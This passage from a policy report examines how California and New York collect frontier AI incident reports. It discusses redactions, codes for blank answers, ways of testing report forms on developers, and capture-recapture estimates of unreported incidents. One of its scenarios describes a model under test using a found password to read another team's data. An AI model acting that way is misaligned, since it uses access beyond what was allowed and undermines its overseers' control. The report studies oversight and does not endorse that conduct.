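| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied the computing | 9 |
| Security measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Which outside parties it contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
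| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Twelve companies published capability results, which help sell a model, but only four published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits. The gap is roughly what the laboratory game would predict, although some companies may have had no risk results to publish.

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed their training compute. Their models were small, costing about $10 million and $7–8 million to build, so they probably had fewer secrets to protect than a frontier developer. The companies that disclosed the least about compute built the most compute-intensive models, by Epoch AI's estimates. Public documents are therefore least informative about the models nearest the legal threshold.

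IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a company's choice. Five of the biggest American developers scored in the middle, perhaps because they wanted to avoid a bad ranking but had little to gain from a very good one.

Some points were missing because the researchers had failed to find an answer, not because the company had refused to give one. Companies could reply to their draft scores, and on average each clarified or corrected about 19 items. The average score then rose by almost ten points, mostly because of these replies. For six companies that had submitted no report, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found more than the researchers had on 13 items per company and less on 8.

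It can also be hard to tell whether a company has answered at all. Two researchers separately scored all 1,300 items and disagreed on 138. A regulator that counts unusable answers as blanks would need a written standard for "unusable".

The index covers only companies the researchers chose to score. Several others declined to take part. One said it was not an AI developer, another said this sort of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

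In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and recorded "No information found" for all five. Yet OpenAI had told the institute in a survey that it had formal incident response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents. The two findings don't conflict, because such plans need not include reporting to a government, but they show that a missing public document is weak evidence about what a company does internally.

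The Chinese developer Z.ai reported in the same survey having a documented emergency plan and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were already under Chinese rules that require providers to report unlawful content to the authorities, but those rules do not target catastrophic risk. SB 53's reporting duty began after the institute's search, so American developers now have a legal reason to set up such procedures.

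### Redactions under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Redactions at least show readers where something is missing. The text the California Legislature enacted lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, such as its safety framework and its report on a new model. Redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

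The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York permits redactions on the same grounds and also requires justification and record-keeping, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

"Redacted: trade secret" gives the reason for a redaction but doesn't describe what was removed. "We removed two paragraphs on how we trained the model to resist attacks, to protect trade secrets" does both, and a reader can see that the test results are still there. The amount of missing text is a poor guide to its importance, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. A firm could often replace a number with a range instead of removing it. If a model solved 72 of 160 hacking tasks, "between 60 and 90" would hide the exact figure but still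 let officials compare the model with a predecessor that solved 30.

Someone still has to check whether a company's justification for a redaction is true. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original New York bill would have let the Attorney General see a company's unredacted safety protocol. California's SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted originals but gives officials no routine way to read them, so the state would probably need a subpoena.

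A law could instead require developers to send the original through the confidential portal when they publish the redacted version. That would take little work, since they must keep the original anyway, but it would make the state's files a more attractive target for hackers. Officials could reduce that risk by requesting only a few originals, chosen at random, each year.

SB 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, not incident reports or internal-use summaries. A developer that blacks out part of an incident report therefore needs some other legal ground, such as a conflicting federal contract. Martinez is concerned that this limit may force a company to choose between obeying the law and honoring a contract with a third party. However, the reports and summaries are confidential, and officials must consider trade secrets before sharing an incident report.

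California's annual report will have further gaps, because the Office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Office could state how many reports it left out and on which grounds, so that readers don't mistake its omissions for an absence of incidents.

### Four codes in place of a blank

A form can require firms to say why a box has no number. Four codes would cover the four developers with empty boxes, and firms would have to add a short explanation to each code they use.

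| Code | What the firm adds | How officials count it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which logs staff searched | No incident |
| Not known | Which record is missing, who might hold it, and when the firm expects to know | Could be either |
| Not applicable | The fact that rules the question out | Leave the firm out of the total |
| Withheld | The legal or contractual ground, and who could release the answer | Could be either |

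Alder would choose "not known", Birch "withheld" and Cedar "not applicable". Dogwood would have to give its number, withhold it openly or lie.

Wan and colleagues already use a similar approach. They give a company the point if it says it does not hold the information and names the party that does. They generally also give the point when a contract forbids disclosure and the company clearly explains the obligation.

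The codes would change the earlier estimate. If one of the three silent firms had no model running, another answers "not known" and the third answers "withheld", nine firms are left and the range narrows to between 11 and 33 percent. But if two of the six firms that said "no" also have to name the logs they searched, realise they searched none and switch to "not known", the upper limit rises to 56 percent. The range widens because the earlier estimate counted those two firms as free of incidents although neither had checked its logs.

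The explanations would add little paperwork. If a firm codes eight of a form's 40 items and each explanation takes 15 minutes to write, the filing takes two more hours. Ten firms filing every quarter would produce 320 explanations a year, which an official could read in about 27 hours at five minutes each.

A bigger problem is that Dogwood could answer "not known" to avoid both disclosing the number and drawing the suspicion that "withheld" would attract. Officials could require a firm that gives this answer two quarters in a row to start keeping the record or explain why it can't. Auditors could also search the logs of a few randomly chosen firms that claimed not to know.

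If Dogwood's 11 cases were found, the state would have a false written statement to act on, which it would not have if Dogwood had left the box empty. But SB 53's ban on false statements may not cover the codes, so a legislature would need to explicitly extend the ban to them.

"Withheld" has the opposite problem, because officials may take it as a yes. A firm that withholds an item for the first time just after a publicised break-in reveals more than one that has always withheld it. Developers could therefore declare in advance which items they will always withhold and why. That would protect firms like Birch, whose contracts never change between quarters, and officials could still see when a firm departed from its usual practice.

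SB 53 lists what California's reporting mechanism must include but doesn't limit it to those items, so the Office could probably add the codes without a new law. New York's DIGIT could probably do the same.

Firms will still leave some boxes empty. An official should first call the firm, because companies in the transparency index filled many gaps when researchers gave them a chance to reply. If the firm still gives no answer or code, officials could treat the blank as a yes when deciding whom to audit and as unknown when publishing statistics, so that the public figures don't include unproven incidents.

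## How can a form be tested on a dozen firms?

The codes for empty boxes, the yes-or-no questions about incidents and the table on cyber risk are all drafts that no developer has tried to use. A statistical agency would test such wording on businesses before relying on the answers, but an AI regulator has very few businesses to test it on. The Commerce Department expected its abandoned 2024 rule to cover no more than about 15 companies, and a state law with a similar threshold probably covers about as many.

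An agency that surveys thousands of firms can test a draft on fifty and still have plenty of respondents who have never seen it, but a state that tested its form on every frontier developer would have none. The developers also have a stake in the wording, and OpenAI has already proposed its own definition of a reportable incident. When a developer's lawyer tells an interviewer that "circumvented its controls" is confusing, the lawyer may be confused or may want a narrower phrase.

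### How statistical agencies test business forms

The European Statistics Code of Practice expects agencies to test questionnaires before collecting data, and US federal guidelines call for trying out new questions in interviews. Neither applies to a state's AI safety form. Even agencies that should follow these rules don't always do so. Moore, Bavdaž and colleagues found in *Development and Testing of Business Survey Questionnaires* that 53 of 90 national agencies with business surveys tested the questions by talking to businesses.

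That study also shows the danger of testing too little. Moore and colleagues tried their own questionnaire on one agency before sending it out. They later dropped several agencies' answers, partly because respondents had misunderstood the vocabulary. The questionnaire used "coding" to mean sorting interview answers into themes, but some respondents thought it meant the codes in standard classifications.

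*Qualitative Testing for Official Establishment Survey Questionnaires* (Bavdaž, Giesen and colleagues, 2019) cites a norm of 5 to 25 interviews for studies of this kind and advises testers to continue until no new problems emerge. It also recommends using more than one method and testing again after each revision. It acknowledges that few studies have measured how much this kind of testing improves a form, so its advice relies partly on professional judgement.

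An American farm survey shows why one method may not be enough. Users of official grain figures suspected that some grain was being counted twice, once by farmers and once by commercial stores. *Conducting Small-Scale Multimethod Questionnaire Evaluation* (Ridolfo and Thompson, 2023) describes how the National Agricultural Statistics Service interviewed 16 farmers about the paper form and found no major misunderstanding. The researchers then listened to 60 recorded telephone interviews from the live survey. Interviewers had substantially reworded the questions half the time, and in a fifth to a third of the calls they never mentioned key conditions, such as the date the figures applied to.

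Ridolfo and Thompson could not tell whether the rewording had produced wrong figures. The interviews with farmers could not have revealed any errors it caused, because the testers had used the official wording. A test of an AI safety form would miss the same kind of error if it stopped at the lawyer who receives the form, since the lawyer will probably reword the questions before sending them to the engineers.

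### The redesign of a foreign investment survey

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis surveys foreign-owned companies in the United States every quarter and every year. In 2004 it asked the Census Bureau to help redesign both forms, because companies often misunderstood them. *From Start to Pilot* (Tuttle, Morrison and Willimack) describes the project, which took about three years.

The researchers began with the Bureau's analysts, who check the returned forms. In three group discussions and an interview with a supervisor, the analysts ranked the questions by difficulty. The researchers then listened to six telephone calls between analysts and companies. The analysts often explained parts of the form that were unclear, and the researchers later used those explanations to write shorter instructions.

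Next they visited 28 companies that had recently filed. One respondent described in detail the transactions he had entered in a section on "foreign affiliates of the foreign parent", or FAFPs. He then read the section's introduction, apparently for the first time, and asked, "What is an FAFP?" An insurance company had followed its industry regulator's rules instead of the survey's, so it left out a subsidiary with $2 billion in assets. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using the federal definition of a control incident to answer California's questions.

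The researchers moved the instructions from a separate booklet to beside the questions, turned the most important instructions into yes-or-no questions, and added small diagrams of company structures. They tested drafts in 60 interviews at 59 companies, revising after each round. The annual form went through five rounds and the quarterly form through three, with seven to ten interviews per round.

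Some of the changes failed. The diagrams worked for simple ownership structures, but with more complicated ones, some respondents seized on a detail that resembled their own company and answered wrongly. Even a small mismatch, such as "U.S. affiliate" in a diagram and "this U.S. affiliate" in the question, could distract people. Questions about rare kinds of ownership confused most companies, which did not have them. In one section of the annual form, the researchers replaced a series of questions and diagrams with one question and longer instructions.

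In June 2006 the Bureau mailed the new quarterly form to 657 companies and the old one to the other 3,343 in the sample. Companies could decline the new form but then had to file the old one. About 350 returned it within eight weeks. The researchers interviewed 23 of them. They also put four questions about the design at the end of the form.

Around 80 percent of respondents preferred instructions near the questions, and two-thirds found the diagrams helpful. Half found the new form harder to complete than the old one, while 43 percent found it easier. The answers about the diagrams are weak evidence because the interviews had shown that people could misread a diagram without noticing.

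Nearly all the companies interviewed had filled in the new form by copying item by item from the previous quarter's report. Firms can therefore repeat old mistakes on a better form, although a few experienced respondents did discover instructions they had never seen. This is a reason for AI regulators to test a form before firms first use it, because a developer that misread the question about internal use in its first Californian filing may repeat the mistake every quarter.

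Tuttle and colleagues could not show that the new form produced more accurate data. They tried to compare how often the Bureau's computers flagged errors on the two forms, but the result was inconclusive. They also warned that a better form may at first trigger more error flags, because companies that start reading the instructions change their figures.

### Interviews and scenarios inside developers

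The first step costs a state almost nothing. Officials in California have handled a year of filings and, like the Bureau's analysts, know which questions they had to explain.

Testers could hold cognitive interviews at each developer with the lawyer who would draft a real report, the engineer who would supply the facts and the executive who would approve it. Each would answer the draft questions about an invented incident.

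A small population helps because testers can visit every firm. If a phrase confuses 3 of 12 developers, interviewing five at random gives an 84 percent chance of including at least one of the three, and interviewing all 12 would include all three. But each firm can see the form for the first time only once. The Census Bureau recruited new companies for every round of testing. A regulator could run three rounds with four developers each, but it would have no new firms left to test the changes made after the last round.

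To limit lobbying, testers should ask people to apply the wording and leave opinions about it to a public consultation in which firms sign their comments. They could also give the same tasks to people with less at stake, such as outside evaluators and former employees. If the developers' lawyers all find a phrase unclear but the evaluators apply it consistently, officials have reason to doubt the lawyers, but if both groups struggle, the phrase needs rewording.

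The regulator would use interviews to learn how people reason and written scenarios to check whether they reach the same answer. Each scenario would describe an event in half a page, and the respondent would decide whether the firm had to report it. For example, a model under test might find a password in a file and use it to read another team's data, without affecting anyone outside the company. The regulator would send 20 scenarios to the legal, security and safety research teams at every developer at the same time, so that the teams had little chance to coordinate their answers.

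Suppose the legal and security teams at one developer answer as follows.

| | Security: report | Security: don't report |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal: report** | 6 | 1 |
| **Legal: don't report** | 5 | 8 |

The teams agree on 14 of the 20 scenarios, or 70 percent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Legal would report 35 percent of the events and security 55 percent. Two teams answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.45, or 48.5 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement score, measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the teams covered:

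κ = (0.70 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two trained researchers sorting the recorded farm interviews reached 0.94. They had a detailed list of categories to follow, so people applying a legal definition will probably score lower. But at a kappa of 0.42, the number of incidents a developer reports would depend heavily on which team looked at them first.

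The individual disagreements are more useful than the score. In five of the six, security would report the event and legal would not. Six cases are too few to show that lawyers read the law more narrowly, but the same pattern at a dozen firms would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the teams within each firm agreed, but seven firms would report an event and five would not, the firms would have settled on different interpretations of the definition, and the regulator would need to tighten it.

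Specialists already disagree in this way about a real event, the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI argues that the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report it, but Hennis writes that the Act may not have.

A question can fail even when every team gives the same answer. They could all agree that the 20 visa applications were not reportable when the legislators had meant to include them, so officials should write down the intended answers before sending out the scenarios. The test also measures understanding and gives little evidence of candour, because a developer could answer cautiously in the test and then read the law narrowly when a real report might lose it a contract.

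### Practice filings and follow-ups

Respondents to a scenario are given all the facts, whereas staff in a real incident have to find them. A dry run tests this fact-finding. Each developer would fill in the draft form for one of its own past incidents, from its records and within the legal deadline, while an official noted how long it took, whom the staff had to ask and which boxes they could not complete. OpenAI might use the RubyGems attack and Anthropic the false police tip.

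A dry run would also show whether developers want to use the form. The Agricultural Statistics Service found that some large grain companies preferred to send files exported from their own records. The files had different column labels and units, so staff had to edit them by hand. A developer might similarly want to attach its internal account of an incident and leave the boxes empty.

The exercise would be easier than a real filing, because everyone already knows how the incident ended. Developers without a public incident would probably choose a tidy example of their own. Their lawyers may also worry that a practice form could become evidence, as OpenAI's count of its losses of control did. To reduce that risk, the official could read the form at the company's office and take away only notes about the wording, though a court might still order the company to produce the form.

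After the first real filings, a response analysis survey, which asks firms how they arrived at their answers, could cover every firm that reported. Census Bureau researchers interviewed companies two to four weeks after they filed. Nearly all had kept their working papers, which helped them reconstruct how they had reached each figure. An interviewer could ask an AI developer for the emails its staff exchanged while preparing an answer, and see where the question changed as it was passed along.

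Developers that filed nothing should be interviewed too. The interviewer could ask which events they considered reporting and why they decided not to. With so few firms, this might take a week, and it would help officials interpret a year with no reports. Firms will speak more freely if a university or another agency asks the questions and does not pass the answers to the Attorney General.

Of these methods, only a yearly record check can catch a firm that hides an incident both on the form and from the interviewer. A dozen firms are too few to estimate a general error rate, since one badly run developer could account for most of the errors. But officials could still correct individual answers and see which questions produced wrong ones.

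### Why an experiment should use employees

The usual way to compare two wordings is to give each to a random half of the respondents. With 12 developers, six would get each version. Suppose five of the six firms with the new wording answer correctly, compared with one of the six with the old wording. Even if the wording had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time. Any realistic improvement would be smaller, so this test could not reliably distinguish it from chance.

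The firms would also be reporting different incidents, so their answers might differ for reasons unrelated to the form. The state would have two sets of figures for that year that it could not add together.

The regulator could get a larger sample by testing the form on the firms' employees. If each of the 12 developers lent 20 people for half an hour, 240 people could judge the same scenarios, half using the old wording and half the new. If 60 percent chose the intended answer to a scenario with the old wording and 75 percent with the new one, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 12 points. Colleagues may interpret the wording the same way, so the regulator should assign employees to the two wordings at random within each firm.

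The result would show which wording individuals understand better, but not what the firm would file after its lawyers had read the answer.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

None of these tests measures how many incidents are missing from the state's files. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of the fish in the lake.

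Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year. Outside sources, such as affected companies and independent researchers, find 10, and 4 of those are also among the 12. The developers therefore reported 4 of the 10 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 percent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Developers and outsiders together know of 12 + 10 − 4, or 18 incidents, so about 12 are unknown to both.

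The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If officials had mistaken two accounts of one event for separate incidents, they would have found only 3 matches and the estimate would be 40. With 5 matches it would be 24. A common formula for small samples gives about 28, with a 95 percent range that extends to about 41.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to find an incident whether or not the developer reported it. This is often false. A dramatic break-in attracts researchers and leaves the developer little choice but to report it, while a quiet one may escape both. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Statisticians measure the link between the sources with an odds ratio. A ratio of 3 means that the odds of a developer reporting an incident are three times as high if outsiders also found it.

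| Odds ratio | Incidents unknown to both | Estimated total | Share that developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| 3 | 36 | 54 | 22% |
| 5 | 60 | 78 | 15% |

The estimate can also be too high. If developers do not bother to report incidents that newspapers have already covered, the overlap will be too small. But for most reporting systems, the overlap is more likely to be too large, so 30 is better read as a low estimate. That figure also leaves out incidents confined to a developer's own network.

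In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden and Ozonoff (2008) applied the method to injuries in six American states from 1998 to 2001. They matched the injuries that employers had reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics with workers' compensation claims, using names, dates and employers. Two people judged the doubtful matches, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 across the states.

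Assuming the two sources were independent, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the federal survey had captured between 51 and 76 percent of the injuries, depending on the state, that the compensation systems had captured between 65 and 93 percent, and that about 69,000 injuries were in neither. They expected the sources to be linked, because the same person may handle both reports and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either. With an odds ratio of 5, the estimated number of injuries that the survey missed rose from almost 340,000 to more than 610,000. Boden and Ozonoff could not determine the true odds ratio from two sources alone, so they could only show how much the estimates depend on it.

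*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* checked the method against a fuller count in Norway. Estimates from two registers of deaths at work did not differ significantly from the number of deaths found across four. That is encouraging, but a death at work is much harder to overlook or redefine than an AI agent's misuse of a password.

With larger numbers, the method can also show whose incidents are reported less often. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used two registers containing 82,949 different injuries. It estimated that 22.6 percent of injuries to workers in insecure jobs went unreported, compared with 15 percent for workers in standard employment. A state with 18 known AI incidents could not divide them into groups, because some groups would have no incidents that appear in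 both sources.

Both California and New York must let members of the public report incidents, and these reports could provide the second source. Officials should exclude public reports that only repeat a developer's announcement, since these would inflate the overlap. They would also need to match the two sets of reports, which would be much easier if the forms asked for the name of the affected organisation. The items that the statutes require, which Counsel Stack reproduces for California and IRMI for New York, do not include that name.

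### Whether existing forms were tested

There is no public evidence that California, New York or the European Commission tested its form on the people who would complete it, though any of them may have done so privately.

The Cal OES portal page describes what developers must file and when, but doesn't mention testing the form. California had little time, since SB 53 took effect just over three months after the governor signed it. New York had more time but few staff. Its AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), about seven weeks before the portal opened. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal is behind a login, so outsiders cannot read the questions.

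From 26 September to 7 November 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on one of the EU's two templates, the draft for high-risk systems under Article 73. It invited comments on the template and its guidance, and asked for examples of how the rules interact with other reporting duties. A consultation collects the opinions of organisations that choose to respond, many of which want lighter duties, but it does not show what a compliance officer would enter in each box.

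It is unknown how the consultation changed the template. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the Commission to publish final guidance after the consultation, but in May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the drafts, with no list of changes. If legislators adopt the proposed delay to the rules for high-risk systems, the Commission will have time to test the template properly.

Digital Policy Alert mentions no trial of the other template, the one for general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic would use.

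### A calendar for the first year

If 12 developers had to switch to a new form on 1 July 2027, a state could test it in the first half of that year while they continued to use the old one.

| When | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| January | Lists the questions that officials had to explain to developers in 2026, and drafts new wording |
| February to April | Holds three rounds of interviews, each with three people at four developers, and revises after each round |
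| May | Sends 20 scenarios to three teams at every developer, and runs the wording experiment with employees |
| June | Watches each developer complete a practice filing, and makes the final changes |
| July | Puts the new form into use |
| July to December | Interviews each firm within four weeks of its first filing |
| October | Asks firms that have filed nothing which events they considered |
| November | Checks a sample of answers against records, and estimates the number of unreported incidents |
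| December | Publishes the test results and a list of changes to the form |

The burden on developers would be modest. Each would spend about 30 hours over the year, including the wording experiment and the follow-up interview, if an interview takes an hour and a half, the scenarios take each team an hour, and a practice filing takes 10 hours.

California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027 (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), too early for this work to improve it. California's second and New York's first are due a year later. Both would cover a year in which the form had changed partway through, so the states should count the incidents from each half of 2027 separately.

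New York may not have enough staff to run the whole calendar. If so, it could drop the wording experiment, which is useful only when officials have two good versions to choose between. It could also share the scenario test with California, which uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. It should keep the October interviews with firms that have filed nothing.
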